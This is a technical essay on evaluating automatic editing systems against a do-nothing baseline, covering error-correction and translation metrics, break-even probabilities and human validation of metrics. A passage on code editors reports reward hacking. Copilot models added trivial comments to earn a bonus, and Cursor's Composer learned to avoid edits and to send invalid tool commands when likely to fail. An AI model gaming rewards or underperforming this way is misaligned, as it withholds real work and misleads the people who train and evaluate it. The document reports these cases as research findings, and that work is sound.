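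Felice and Briscoe see the disagreement as a question about what error correction is for. A user may prefer a system that fixes little but reliably improves the text. A developer also needs precision and recall to see what to work on next.

### Correcting machine translations

WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, has long compared editing systems with doing nothing. In its automatic post-editing task, systems correct the output of a translation program, and the official baseline is the unedited translation. *Findings of the WMT 2019 Shared Task on Automatic Post-Editing* (Chatterjee, Federmann and colleagues, 2019) calls this baseline a "do-nothing" system. Professional translators correct the same translations to produce the references. The main metric is translation edit rate (TER), roughly the number of edits per 100 words needed to turn the output into the reference, so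 lower scores are better.

The organisers report gains in TER points. Dividing each gain by the baseline's TER shows what share of the remaining errors the best system removed:

| Year and languages | Baseline TER | Best system's gain | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, English–German | 24.76 | 3.24 | 13% |
| 2017, English–German | 24.48 | 4.88 | 20% |
| 2017, German–English | 15.55 | 0.26 | 2% |
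| 2018, English–German, phrase-based translation | 24.24 | 6.24 | 26% |
| 2018, English–German, neural translation | 16.84 | 0.38 | 2% |
| 2019, English–German, neural translation | 16.84 | 0.78 | 5% |
| 2019, English–Russian, neural translation | 16.16 | −0.43 | −3% |

Good translations leave less room for improvement, and they are also harder to improve. Edits closed between 13% and 26% of the gap on the weaker translations, but 5% or less on the better ones. If less room were the only difference, the gains in points would shrink but the share of the gap would stay about the same. Chatterjee and colleagues suggest that good translations give a system fewer corrections to learn from, and that any change to a perfect translation counts against the system. In the English–Russian test, 61.4% of the items needed no edit, and none of the four entries beat the baseline.

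Scoring an edit by its improvement on the original pushes developers toward caution. To stop its system from rewriting acceptable text, a team from Fondazione Bruno Kessler, an Italian research institute, had it first predict whether a translation needed no, light or heavy editing.

For its 2025 error-correction task, WMT (2025) asked for better translations with as few changes as possible. The main metric was ΔCOMET. COMET is a neural network trained on human ratings to predict translation quality, and ΔCOMET is its score for the corrected translation minus its score for the original. Doing nothing therefore scores exactly zero. A secondary metric related the gain to the amount of editing:

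Gain-to-edit ratio = ΔCOMET / TER between the original and the corrected translation

*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) confirms that the organisers used both metrics. Three teams submitted six systems, all built on language models, to correct 6,000 translations from English into six languages. Four of the six made the translations worse on average. SurreyPAI-S1 came first, with an average gain of 0.020, and Phrase-S1 gained 0.003. As in earlier years, the gains were largest where the original translations were weakest. Five of the six systems improved the Icelandic translations, but only one improved the Japanese.

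SurreyPAI-S1 won a minimal-editing contest by retranslating the text. Its gain-to-edit ratio of 0.016 implies more than one edit per word. On Icelandic, it had the largest gain (0.037), but Phrase-S3 gained 0.027 with far less rewriting, so Phrase-S3's ratio was more than twice as high (0.063 versus 0.027).

The ratio works poorly for systems that do harm. SurreyPAI-S2 lowered quality by 0.011 on average and Pacifico by 0.006, yet SurreyPAI-S2 had the better ratio (−0.007 compared with −0.033). It had rewritten much more, and dividing by a larger amount of editing made the damage look smaller. The ratio is also undefined for an agent that changes nothing, because it is zero divided by zero.

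WMT (2026) no longer includes error correction in its evaluation subtasks. In a new subtask, systems identify translations that contain no errors and can be released without further human work.

### When the source is nearly perfect

An improvement score divides by the room for improvement, so it becomes unstable when that room is small. In a 1,000-word document with one wrong word, fixing that word gives an ERR of 100%. Missing it and changing three correct words gives −300%, although 99.6% of the words are still right.

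Van der Goot and colleagues got a similar result when they tested whether normalising posts helped a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of sentences. In one English collection, only 1% of the words needed normalising. The parser scored 60.0 on the raw posts, 60.4 after people had normalised them, and 59.1 after ÚFAL had. With the human version as the maximum, ÚFAL's improvement score is (59.1 − 60.0) / (60.4 − 60.0) = −2.25. In another collection, where 31% of the words needed normalising, ÚFAL raised the parser's score from 53.7 to 58.6 and people raised it to 60.8, so ÚFAL's improvement score is 0.69.

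ÚFAL gained 4.9 points on one collection and lost 0.9 on the other, but the average of its two improvement scores is −0.78, which would suggest serious harm. Adding up the changes first and dividing once is safer: (4.9 − 0.9) / (7.1 + 0.4) = 0.53.

The maximum score in the formula is also a choice. Felice describes an experiment by Christopher Bryant and Hwee Tou Ng in which ten people corrected the CoNLL-2014 essays. When each person was scored against the other nine, the average F0.5 was 72.58. Bryant and Ng proposed dividing a system's F0.5 by that figure instead of by 100. Because the null action's F0.5 is zero, this is the improvement formula with human performance as the maximum.

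### Gains and losses on different scales

ERR can't go above 100%, but it has no practical lower limit, so one fault on one dataset can decide whether a system's average looks better or worse than doing nothing. In the 2021 normalisation competition, a system called MaChAmp had a positive ERR on seven of the 12 datasets but an average of −21.3%. Without Italian, where its ERR was −312.9%, its average would have been about +5%. MaChAmp converted all text to lower case, and its five negative scores were all on datasets where the references included capital letters. The Italian score did reflect real harm, since the system spoiled about 23 more words in every 100 than it fixed.

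The I-measure avoids this by dividing a loss by the source's whole score. Applied to plain accuracy, this formula would change MaChAmp's −312.9% on Italian to about −25%. However, a gain and a loss of the same size no longer cancel out. If the source scores 95, a one-point gain adds 0.20 and a one-point loss subtracts only 0.01. An agent could raise one document from 95 to 96, lower another from 95 to 85, and still have a positive average of 0.05.

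The negative scores in the CoNLL-2014 table therefore look milder than they are. CAMB's weighted accuracy was 88.77%, against 93.59% for the source, which gives it a score of −5.15. On the scale used for gains, that score would be about −75. UFC's +1.35 and CAMB's −5.15 are on different scales, so their sizes can't be compared directly.

### Averages that hide damage

Even when gains and losses share a scale, an average can hide a large loss. Lavie and colleagues also scored the 2025 translation systems with chrF++, which compares short runs of characters and words with those in a human translation. Pacifico improved on the original translations by 3 to 10 points in five of the six languages but lost 43 points in Russian. Its average change was −1.4 points, which could be mistaken for a slight decline in every language.

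A person who delegates edits to a ledger or a program needs to know how likely serious damage is, and they can't learn this from the average improvement. Reporting the share of artifacts that ended up worse than the source, along with the largest loss, would take little extra work because the scorer already has a score for each artifact before and after editing.

### The baseline depends on the references

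When a sentence has several acceptable corrections, the I-measure uses the reference that gives the system's output its highest weighted accuracy, then scores the source against the same reference. This keeps each comparison consistent, but it gives each system its own baseline score for making no edits. In the CoNLL-2014 re-ranking, scores for the same unedited essays ranged from 93.59% with the references chosen for CAMB's output to 95.11% with the references that suited the essays best.

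That range of 1.5 points is much wider than UFC's winning margin. UFC's weighted accuracy was 95.09%, compared with 95.03% for the untouched essays on the same references, a difference Felice and Briscoe found statistically significant. But if the untouched essays were also scored against the references that suited them best, they would score 95.11%, higher than all 12 systems.

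## How sure a system must be before an edit pays

UFC, the only CoNLL-2014 system to score higher than the unedited essays, fixed 19 words but missed about 660 others that needed fixing. Making more edits might have fixed more of them, but it would also have spoiled more correct words. Whether the extra edits would have raised its score depends on how likely each one was to be right, and on how many points the scorer adds for a right edit and subtracts for a wrong one.

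### The break-even probability

Suppose a right edit gains g points, a wrong edit loses l points, and making no edit scores zero. If an edit is right with probability p, its expected score is:

p × g − (1 − p) × l

This is positive when p is higher than the break-even probability:

Break-even probability = l / (g + l)

If a wrong edit loses as many points as a right one gains, an edit is worth making when it is more likely to be right than wrong. If a wrong edit loses three times what a right one gains, the agent needs to be more than 75% sure. If a wrong edit loses nothing, any guess is worth making. Exact-match scoring has this effect on a task that certainly needs an edit, because a wrong edit and an untouched file both score zero.

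Few evaluators choose g and l directly, but every scoring rule implies them.

**F-beta.** The formula is easier to work with when written in counts:

F-beta = (1 + β²) × TP / (β² × needed edits + edits made)

Call the bottom of this fraction D. One more edit always raises D by 1, and it raises TP by 1 if it is right, so by p on average. The expected score goes up when (TP + p) / (D + 1) is greater than TP / D, which simplifies to p > TP / D. Since F-beta is (1 + β²) times TP / D, the threshold is:

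Break-even probability = F / (1 + β²)

Here F is the agent's score before the extra edit. At an F0.5 of 0.40, the threshold is 0.40 / 1.25 = 0.32, so the agent can raise its score with edits that are more likely wrong than right. Suppose a text needs 100 edits and an agent has made 75, of which 32 are right, giving it an F0.5 of 0.40. If it makes ten more and gets four right, its F0.5 rises to 0.41, even though it may have fixed four errors and created six.

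Ng and colleagues lowered beta to 0.5 because they thought wrong corrections did more harm than missed ones. But for a system with an F0.5 of 0.40, a wrong edit still lowers the score by less than half as much as a right edit raises it. The confidence a system needs before an edit raises its expected score is above 0.5 only when its F0.5 is above 0.625.

The threshold also depends on the system's current score. UFC's F0.5 was 0.138, which gives a threshold of 0.11, so UFC could have raised its score by making extra edits even if 85% of them were wrong. The threshold is zero for an agent that has made no edits.

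**Weighted accuracy.** In the I-measure's weighted accuracy, A, each change counts w times as much as a word left alone. A right edit turns a missed error into a fixed one, which adds w to the top of the fraction. A wrong edit to a correct word takes 1 off the top. Both add w − 1 to the bottom. The score rises when:

p × w − (1 − p) > A × (w − 1)

Break-even probability = (1 + A × (w − 1)) / (w + 1)

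With w = 2 and A = 0.95, the agent has to be about 65% sure that an edit is correct before making it raises the expected weighted accuracy. An edit with a 50% chance of being correct would therefore lower the weighted accuracy, though it would raise an F0.5 of 0.40.

The formula also works for a whole batch of edits if A is the accuracy of the untouched text. The batch beats doing nothing if its precision is above the threshold. This fits Felice and Briscoe's word-level comparison of the CoNLL-2014 systems, in which UFC had a precision of 73% and none of the other 11 systems reached 50%.

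The 65% threshold applies when wrong edits change correct words. A wrong edit to a word that was already wrong lowers the score much less, because the scorer counts it as only half a needless edit. If an agent is certain that a word is wrong and unsure only about the replacement, the threshold drops to about 31%.

| Scoring rule | Current score | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
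| F0.5 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| F0.5 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Plain accuracy | Any | 0.50 |
| Weighted accuracy, w = 2 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Weighted accuracy, w = 2, word certainly wrong | 0.95 | 0.31 |

### When the references reject a valid edit

In these formulas, p is the probability that the scorer will count an edit as right. That is lower than the probability that the edit is valid, because references contain only some of the valid corrections. Reference coverage is the share of valid corrections that the references would accept:

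Probability of a match = probability that the edit is valid × reference coverage

With 40% coverage, a threshold of 0.32 means an edit must be valid with probability 0.32 / 0.40 = 0.80. Under weighted accuracy, the threshold is 0.65, so the required probability would be 0.65 / 0.40, or about 1.6. Probabilities can't exceed 1, so the agent should leave the text alone even when it is certain that its correction is valid.

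Under F-beta, low coverage does the most harm when it varies by type of correction. If the references accepted 40% of valid corrections of every kind, the agent's F-score and the threshold would fall in proportion, so the required validity would stay the same. But suppose the references accept 90% of valid spelling corrections and only 25% of valid rewordings. At an F0.5 of 0.40, a spelling correction raises the expected score if it is at least 36% likely to be valid, while a rewording lowers it even if it is certain to be valid. The agent then scores best by fixing the spelling and leaving awkward sentences as they are.

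Choshen and Abend (2018), in *Inherent Biases in Reference-based Evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction and Text Simplification*, call this low-coverage bias. Their version of the break-even rule also gives the system credit for leaving a phrase alone when it turns out to have been correct. Under that rule, leaving it alone pays better when:

chance of a valid correction × reference coverage < 1 − chance that the phrase is wrong

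Suppose a system is 80% sure that a phrase is wrong and has a 60% chance of correcting it validly. With 40% coverage, the correction scores 0.24 on average and leaving the phrase alone scores 0.20, so the system should edit. With 30% coverage, the correction scores only 0.18, so the system should leave the phrase alone. If a wrong correction also loses a point, editing breaks even only when coverage is complete.

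### How many corrections a sentence has

Choshen and Abend tested how much of the range of valid corrections a few references cover. They took 52 sentences of up to 15 words from the CoNLL-2014 essays and hired 50 native English speakers online to correct each one, telling them to fix errors without improving the style. One sentence was "Other relatives may have the same possibilities to have such kind of disease." The 50 people wrote 44 different versions, and no more than four people wrote the same one.

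Fifty people cannot produce every valid correction, so Choshen and Abend estimated the rest with UnseenEst, an algorithm designed to estimate how many variants a gene has, including undiscovered ones.

| How many people would choose the correction | Corrections per sentence | Share of people who would choose one of them |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 in 10 | 1.35 | 37% |
| At least 1 in 100 | 8.72 | 58% |
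| At least 1 in 1,000 | 74.34 | 75% |
| Any number | 1,351 | 100% |

Some of the rare corrections could be mistakes. Choshen and Abend had three more people judge them, and even the rarest were valid 78% of the time. The number of valid corrections is therefore probably somewhat below 1,351, but still far more than any evaluator could collect.

They then simulated a perfect system, which always gives a correction that a person might have given. It got an F0.5 of only 0.42 when scored against two references per sentence, as in the contest. Two real systems from 2016 scored higher. Even with 20 references, the perfect system matched one of them exactly only about half the time, and each further reference added about 0.4 percentage points.

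Bryant and Ng propose dividing a system's score by a human's. This would correct for low coverage if low coverage reduced every score by the same proportion, but a system that corrects only errors with few valid corrections loses a smaller share of its score than a person who corrects everything.

Choshen and Abend compared 15 systems with one of the contest's human annotators and found that the systems under-corrected. The annotator changed six words in 36 sentences, while no system did so in more than five. One essay contained the sentence "This is especially to people who are overseas." One annotator changed "to" to "true for" and the other inserted "relevant". No system supplied the missing word. Three changed "to" to "for", one changed "people" to "peoples", one inserted "the", and the rest left the sentence alone.

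Choshen and Abend could not retrain a system with more references because no collection had enough per sentence. Instead, they took one system's 100 best candidates for each sentence and picked the one with the highest F-score against one to ten references. With more references, the selected candidates changed more words. On text simplification, the same procedure left 50 sentences unchanged with one reference and 29 with eight. Because the selection used the references directly, the experiment shows which outputs score best on the metric, rather than what a system would learn in training.

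For each type of error, Choshen and Abend divided the average number of corrections the contest systems made by the number in the references. The systems' count includes invalid corrections.

| Type of error | Systems' corrections as a share of the references' |
|---|---|
| Contractions | 97% |
| Singular or plural nouns | 96% |
| Spelling conventions such as capital letters | 89% |
| Articles and other determiners | 67% |
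| Prepositions | 33% |
| Choice of noun | 28% |
| Punctuation | 20% |
| Choice of verb | 15% |

Except for punctuation, errors with few possible corrections are mostly near the top, and errors with many are near the bottom. Rarity does not explain the pattern, since systems were if anything slightly more likely to attempt the rarer types. But choosing the right verb is also harder than making a noun plural, so the 2014 systems might have avoided verbs under any metric. Whether or not low coverage caused the gap, it gives developers little reason to work on verbs.

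### Rewarding a code editor for holding back

A grader that can recognise an unexpected but valid edit reduces the coverage problem. Microsoft built one to train GitHub Copilot's editing model. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* describes the reward, which is always 0 or 1:

- If the reference makes no edit, the model gets 1 for suggesting nothing and 0 for suggesting anything.
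- If the reference makes an edit and the model suggests nothing, a language model rates that decision from 0 to 1. A rating of at least 0.5 earns a reward of 1.
- If both make an edit, a language model rates the suggestion, treating the reference as one example of a good answer. A rating of at least 0.8 earns a reward of 1, as long as the suggestion also passes automatic checks. For example, code that compiled before the edit must still compile.

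No suggestion gets a negative reward, but when a suggestion is wrong, the model misses the reward it could have gotten by suggesting nothing. If suggesting nothing would be rewarded with probability a, then on average a right edit gains 1 − a compared with suggesting nothing, and a wrong one loses a. The break-even probability is therefore a. When a programmer is halfway through renaming a variable, doing nothing would rarely be acceptable, so even an edit that is unlikely to be right is worth suggesting. When the programmer's intention is unclear and doing nothing would pass 70% of the time, an edit needs to be more than 70% likely to pass.

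Microsoft's team deliberately set a lower bar for suggesting nothing because it found that models did better with real users when the grader was lenient about withholding edits in ambiguous cases. About 21% of the tasks in the first round of this training called for no edit, so a model that never suggested anything would have passed at least that many.

The team also checked whether the model withheld suggestions at the right moments. They collected situations in which programmers had accepted or rejected an earlier suggestion, and counted how often the new model would have suggested nothing. Before reinforcement learning, it suggested nothing 1.59 times as often where programmers had rejected the suggestion as where they had accepted it. After two rounds of training, the ratio was 2.23. A model that never made suggestions, or withheld them at random, would get a ratio of 1.

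In another experiment, the team added a bonus for responses that contained several edits, and some models earned it by adding trivial comments. In an offline test that predicts whether programmers will accept a suggestion, the median acceptance rate was 30.7% for nine models trained with the bonus and 34.4% for nine trained without it. The team dropped the bonus, although other differences between the two groups may explain part of the gap.

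A badly chosen reward can also stop an agent from editing. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how this happened to Composer, the coding agent in the Cursor editor. Cursor retrains Composer on users' reactions, as often as every five hours. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could not lose points for code it didn't write, and it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Such questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward pushed Composer back toward editing, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply until the team changed the reward.

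An earlier version of the reward had a similar flaw. The team threw out training examples in which Composer sent an invalid command to one of its tools. Composer learned to send invalid commands when it was likely to fail at a task, and stopped only after the team began counting them as failures.

In 2025, GitHub published figures on how users responded to successive versions of an earlier Copilot editing model. GitHub trained its first attempt on finished code changes that programmers had submitted for review. That model often did nothing and performed worse than an ordinary language model. Later versions improved on it, but some users found them too eager. The table compares each release with the version it replaced.

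| Measure | April 2025 | May 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions shown | +17.9% | −18.8% | −24.5% |
| Acceptance rate | +10.0% | +23.2% | +26.5% |
| Rate of hiding suggestions | −17.5% | −20.0% | −25.6% |

If the acceptance rate is a share of the suggestions shown, the first two rows together show that the number of accepted suggestions rose by about 30% in April, stayed level in May and fell by about 4% in November. The May release therefore removed nearly a fifth of the suggestions with almost no loss of accepted ones. The November release may have withheld a few that programmers wanted. Some users wanted fewer interruptions, while others wanted the model to make suggestions continuously.

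### Filtering bug fixes at Google

A proposed bug fix takes longer to check than a Copilot suggestion, which is small and can be dismissed with a keystroke. In *Abstain and Validate*, Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues (2025) tested two ways to withhold bad fixes produced by an agent that repairs bugs in Google's code. They ran the agent 20 times on each of 174 human-reported bugs and counted a fix as successful if it passed a test that the agent had not seen. Only 11% of attempts succeeded, and the agent failed all 20 attempts on 73% of the bugs.

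The first filter runs before the agent starts. A small language model reads the bug report, but not the code, and estimates the probability that the agent will succeed. If the estimate is below 0.5, the agent skips the bug.

The second filter checks the finished patch. It first rejects patches that fail to build or break existing tests. A language model then reads the bug report and the original files and lists what a correct fix should do. A second call to the model compares the patch with the list and returns a yes or no and a confidence score. Google can accept every patch that gets a yes, or only those with scores in the top 25% or 10%.

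The filters shrank the set of bugs and raised the success rate. The last three columns of the table are calculated from these results, assuming that a developer reviews one patch per bug and that each correct patch is worth one point. Each column uses a different penalty for a wrong patch.

| Filtering | Bugs with a patch to review | Success rate | Net value if a wrong patch costs 0.05 | Net value if it costs 0.2 | Net value if it costs 1 |
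|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 174 (100%) | 11% | 11.9 | −11.2 | −134.7 |
| Skip unpromising bugs | 39 (22%) | 21% | 6.6 | 2.0 | −22.6 |
| Also require a yes | 33 (19%) | 29% | 8.4 | 4.9 | −13.9 |
| Also require a top-25% score | 25 (14%) | 35% | 7.9 | 5.5 | −7.5 |
| Also require a top-10% score | 12 (7%) | 53% | 6.1 | 5.2 | 0.7 |
| Show nothing | 0 (0%) | – | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The best setting depends on how much harm a wrong patch does. If reviewing one loses a twentieth of what a good patch is worth, Google should show every patch. If it loses a fifth, Google should use the top-25% filter. If a wrong patch cancels out a right one, only the strictest filter beats doing nothing, and only slightly. If a wrong patch does twice as much harm as a right one does good, doing nothing would be best. The strictest filter's 53% success rate is a rough estimate because only 12 bugs remain at that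 setting.

Both filters discarded bugs or patches that should have been kept. The published rates imply that the agent could fix 47 of the 174 bugs at least once, and that the first filter skipped about 30 of those. Cambronero and colleagues found that the second filter let through 54% of successful patches when it only required a yes, 36% with the top-25% cutoff, and 16% with the top-10% cutoff.

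The first filter worked better after the researchers added guidelines for judging a bug report, such as whether it points to the exact file and whether the fix is likely to be small. The success rate for attempts on the remaining bugs rose from 17% to 21%, and the model's probabilities became more realistic. A cutoff of 0.5 means a 50% chance of success only if the probabilities are accurate. A filter can still work if the probabilities only rank the bugs correctly, because developers can choose the cutoff by testing it on past bugs.

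### What a wrong edit costs

A wrong edit can do little harm when someone checks it before it takes effect. On 50 bugs found by Google's automatic error detectors, a patch that passed the bug's test was acceptable about half the time. The strictest filters raised that to 62–65%. But when developers could look at four unfiltered patches that passed the test, at least one was acceptable 74% of the time.

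Reviewing still takes time, and Cambronero and colleagues argue that repeated bad patches also make developers trust the tool less. A developer who reviewed one unfiltered patch for each of the 174 reported bugs would read about 154 wrong patches to find 20 right ones.

A wrong edit does more harm when nobody reviews it, and some agents already submit patches without human review, as Gloaguen and colleagues note. One of the Google bug reports was about a number that should appear without its decimal point in a particular situation. The agent's patch removed the decimal point everywhere, and the strictest filter accepted it. A reviewer who knew the product could have caught the mistake before it reached every part of the program that displayed the number.

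Missed edits have costs too. An unfixed bug continues to cause trouble, and a person has to fix it later. If leaving an error in place costs m, a right edit both gains g and avoids that cost, so the threshold falls:

Break-even probability = l / (g + m + l)

Suppose a right edit adds 1 point and a wrong one subtracts 5. If the flaw is cosmetic and leaving it does no harm, the agent should be at least 83% sure of its edit. If the flaw causes customers' data to be lost and leaving it subtracts 20 points, an edit is worth making when it is only 19% likely to be right. This assumes that a failed repair doesn't make the data loss worse.

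There is still a reasonable case for caution. When an agent returns a file untouched, the user can usually see that nothing happened and ask again or do the work by hand, whereas a plausible wrong edit may go unnoticed for months. But an agent that often declines saves its user little work. Gloaguen's team found that agents with explicit permission to make no change made fewer needless edits but skipped more code that was still broken.

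A single fixed weight on wrong edits cannot suit both supervised and unsupervised agents. Suppose a right edit gains 1, and a wrong edit loses 0.2 when a person reviews it and 4 when it ships unseen. An edit is then worth making if its probability of being right is above 0.17 with review, or above 0.80 without it. A benchmark with a threshold of 0.5 would penalize the supervised agent for offering an edit that is 30% likely to be right, although its user would benefit from seeing it. It would also reward the unsupervised agent for shipping an edit that is 60% likely to be right, although such edits do harm on average.

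### Plotting quality against the share edited

Evaluators can avoid choosing one weight by having the agent give a confidence score with each proposed edit. They then sort the artifacts from most to least confident and plot the success rate of the edits against the share of artifacts edited. The Google results give four points on such a curve, with 53% success at 7% of bugs, 35% at 14%, 29% at 19% and 11% at 100%.

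Each user can then choose the point that suits their own break-even probability. They should judge a looser setting by the edits it would add, since the average can be acceptable even when those edits are bad. Loosening Google's filter from 12 bugs to 25 lowered the success rate from 53% to 35% and raised the expected number of right patches from 6.4 to 8.8. The 13 extra bugs therefore added only about 2.4 right patches, a success rate of 18%. The extra patches are not worth reviewing for a user whose break-even probability is 0.30, even though the average of 35% is above it.

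The shape of the curve also helps distinguish good judgement from reluctance to edit. If an agent's confidence is unrelated to whether its edits are right, the curve is flat, and editing fewer files only means doing less work. If the curve starts high and then falls, the agent's more confident edits are right more often, so it can use confidence to decide which edits to hold back. If two agents' curves cross, one is the better choice for unsupervised work and the other for a user who reviews everything. The null action has no curve because an agent that never edits has no success rate to plot.

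## Which scores agree with human judges

Every scoring rule implies a penalty for a wrong edit, and one way to check that penalty is to ask readers which texts they prefer. The CoNLL-2014 systems are a good test case because different metrics rank them very differently. UFC, which changed only 26 words, ranked first of the 12 systems by the I-measure and tenth by F0.5. In 2015, two groups of researchers had people rank the systems' corrections, with the unedited essays among the candidates.

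### How researchers validate a metric

People first compare several corrections of the same sentence. A formula turns their comparisons into a ranking of the systems, the metric produces its own ranking, and the researchers calculate how well the two agree. They usually report one of two correlation coefficients, which run from −1 (opposite) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (perfect agreement):

- Spearman correlation (ρ) compares only the order of the systems.
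- Pearson correlation (r) compares the scores themselves, so one extreme score can have a large effect.

A simple way to turn comparisons into a ranking is Expected Wins, a system's average chance of beating another system when ties don't count:

Expected Wins = average, over all opponents, of wins / (wins + losses)

TrueSkill, which Microsoft developed to match players in Xbox games, also estimates ability from wins and losses and tracks how uncertain each estimate is.

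### Eight judges and the unedited essays

Grundkiewicz, Junczys-Dowmunt and Gillian (2015) ran the larger study, *Human Evaluation of Grammatical Error Correction Systems*. They sampled from the contest's 1,312 test sentences, mostly choosing ones that the 12 systems corrected differently. Eight native English speakers with a background in linguistics ranked up to five versions of a sentence at a time, drawn from the systems' corrections and the unedited text. The judges saw the original sentence in context but no reference correction, and they had no instructions on what to count as better.

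Agreement between judges was low, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.29, where 0 means they agreed no more often than by chance and 1 means they always agreed. When the same judge ranked the same versions twice, kappa was still only 0.46.

The table shows where six of the 13 candidates came. The F0.5 places are for the full test set.

| Candidate | Human judges | F0.5 | I-measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMU | 1 | 3 | 7 |
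| RAC | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| CAMB | 3 | 1 | 12 |
| UFC | 6 | 10 | 1 |
| Unedited essays | 11 | 13 | 2 |
| NTHU | 12 | 5 | 13 |

The judges ranked the unedited essays 11th of 13. F0.5 ranked them last and the I-measure ranked them second, so F0.5 was much closer to the judges' view. Excluding ties, judges preferred UFC's version of a sentence to the original 73% of the time, the best result of any system, compared with 68% for AMU and 58% for CAMB. UFC ranked only sixth overall because it rarely changed anything, and an unchanged sentence loses to another system's good correction.

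CAMB's 58% is hard to reconcile with the I-measure's word counts, in which CAMB spoiled more words than it fixed. Either many of the "spoiled" words were acceptable rewordings missing from the references, or the judges gave more weight to the words CAMB fixed than to the ones it spoiled.

F0.5 had a Spearman correlation of 0.692 with the human ranking, compared with −0.154 for the I-measure and −0.346 for BLEU. Of the beta values that Grundkiewicz and colleagues tried, 0.18 gave the highest correlation, 0.758. A beta of 0.1 gave 0.670, and a beta of 1 gave 0.648. At an F-score of 0.40, lowering beta from 0.5 to 0.18 raises the break-even probability from 0.32 to 0.39.

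These correlations are imprecise because they come from only 13 candidates. With this few, a correlation must be above about 0.55 or below about -0.55 to differ significantly from zero at the usual 5% level. F0.5 meets that threshold, but the results for the I-measure and BLEU are compatible with no relation. The sample is also too small to establish that a beta of 0.18 is better than 0.5, especially since the researchers chose 0.18 because it fit these same rankings.

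The overall ranking also hides large differences between the judges:

| Place given by judge | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited essays | 12 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 9 | 5 | 8 | 7 |
| UFC | 10 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 11 | 8 |
| CAMB | 1 | 5 | 11 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 4 |

Judge 1 ranked CAMB, which made many edits, first and the unedited essays next to last. Judges 3 and 6 ranked the unedited essays above CAMB's. Some of this disagreement is chance, because each judge ranked at most 400 sets of sentences and judge 7 ranked only 70. But the rankings of judges 1 and 6 had a correlation of just 0.19, so they probably disagreed about what editing is worth. On average, one judge's ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the ranking of the other seven, which is about as high as F0.5's correlation with the judges, so a metric can hardly be expected to do much better.

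### A second ranking of the same systems

In *Ground Truth for Grammatical Error Correction Metrics*, Napoles, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2015) had three native speakers rank the output of the same 12 systems, the unedited text and a human correction, four at a time. The human correction ranked first. Among the other 13, the unedited text ranked fifth, six places higher than in the other study. The eight judges in that study differed by even more than six places in where they individually ranked it, so a panel of three could easily rank it fifth by chance.

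The original version of GLEU agrees with the three judges on where the unedited essays rank, and the revised version agrees with the eight. Choosing a version by their rank alone would therefore mean choosing which panel of judges to trust.

Chollampatt and Ng later reanalysed the eight judges' data. They added significance tests and a comparison sentence by sentence, for which they used Kendall's τ:

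τ = (comparisons where the metric agrees with people − comparisons where it disagrees) / all comparisons

| Metric | Eight judges, original analysis (ρ) | Three judges (ρ) | Eight judges, reanalysis (ρ) | Eight judges, single sentences (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F0.5 | 0.692 | 0.429 | 0.687 | 0.266 |
| GLEU, revised | – | 0.401 | 0.407 | 0.321 |
| I-measure | −0.154 | −0.005 | −0.385 | 0.293 |
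| BLEU | −0.346 | −0.225 | – | – |

The GLEU figure for the three judges is the corrected one that Napoles and colleagues published in 2016. The original version had a higher Spearman correlation, 0.555. The corrected version's Pearson correlation was 0.549, against 0.358 for F0.5, which made GLEU look clearly better. Chollampatt and Ng found that GLEU's advantage on Pearson correlation was not statistically significant in the larger dataset, and that it depended on one very weak system, IPN. Without IPN, GLEU's Pearson correlation fell from 0.691 to 0.500, below the 0.593 for F0.5. They also found that the GLEU software had inverted the brevity penalty until June 2017, so earlier GLEU results are doubtful.

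I-measure scores agreed with human judgments of single sentences but not with human rankings of systems. One possible reason is that the human ranking counts how many sentences a system wins, while the I-measure adds up words over the whole test set. A system that slightly improves ten sentences and ruins one can do well in the human ranking and badly on the I-measure. *Rethinking Evaluation Metrics for Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) argues that metrics should rank systems by the same process as the human evaluation, which would remove this mismatch.

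The 13 candidates produced only 5.7 different versions of a sentence on average, and people judged more than half of the pairs to be ties. The sentence-level figures in the table leave out these ties. When Chollampatt and Ng gave metrics credit for predicting them, F0.5 did best, at 0.348, compared with 0.242 for the I-measure and 0.237 for GLEU. F0.5 gives many pairs of corrections the same score, which raises its agreement with people when they see no difference and lowers it when they do.

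### A test with no judges

Choshen and Abend (2018), in *Automatic Metric Validation for Grammatical Error Correction*, show how unstable such correlations are. They recalculated BLEU's correlation with the eight judges' ranking and got 0.455, compared with −0.346 in the original analysis. They used TrueSkill instead of Expected Wins and probably calculated BLEU differently. With the three judges' ranking, BLEU's correlation was −0.126. Combining both sets of judgements gave correlations of 0.771 for GLEU, 0.626 for F0.5 and 0.143 for BLEU. Similarity to the unedited source had a correlation of −0.481, so judges tended to give lower ranks to systems that made fewer changes, though this result just missed statistical significance.

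Choshen and Abend also built MAEGE, a test that needs neither judges nor systems. It starts from a learner's sentence and an annotator's list of edits that would fully correct it. Applying the edits one at a time produces a chain of sentences, each assumed to be better than the last. They then made versions of the whole test set averaging from zero to ten edits per sentence, and checked whether each metric scored the more corrected versions higher.

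In the main experiment, a metric received a random sentence from the chain as its "source". This sentence could already be almost perfect, and some outputs were worse than their source. In a second experiment, the source was always the learner's original.

| Metric | Correlation with a random source (ρ) | Correlation with the original as source (ρ) |
|---|---|---|
| F0.5 | 0.06 | 0.88 |
| GLEU | 0.74 | 0.95 |
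| BLEU | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| SARI | −0.55 | 0.80 |
| Grammar checker, no references | 0.97 | 0.84 |

F0.5 gives the lowest possible score to an unchanged source that needs even one edit. This does no harm when the source is always the worst of the sentences being compared, and researchers have validated F0.5 mainly under that condition. But F0.5 is almost useless for telling a good set of texts from a bad one when the source may be nearly right, as with an agent that edits mostly correct files.

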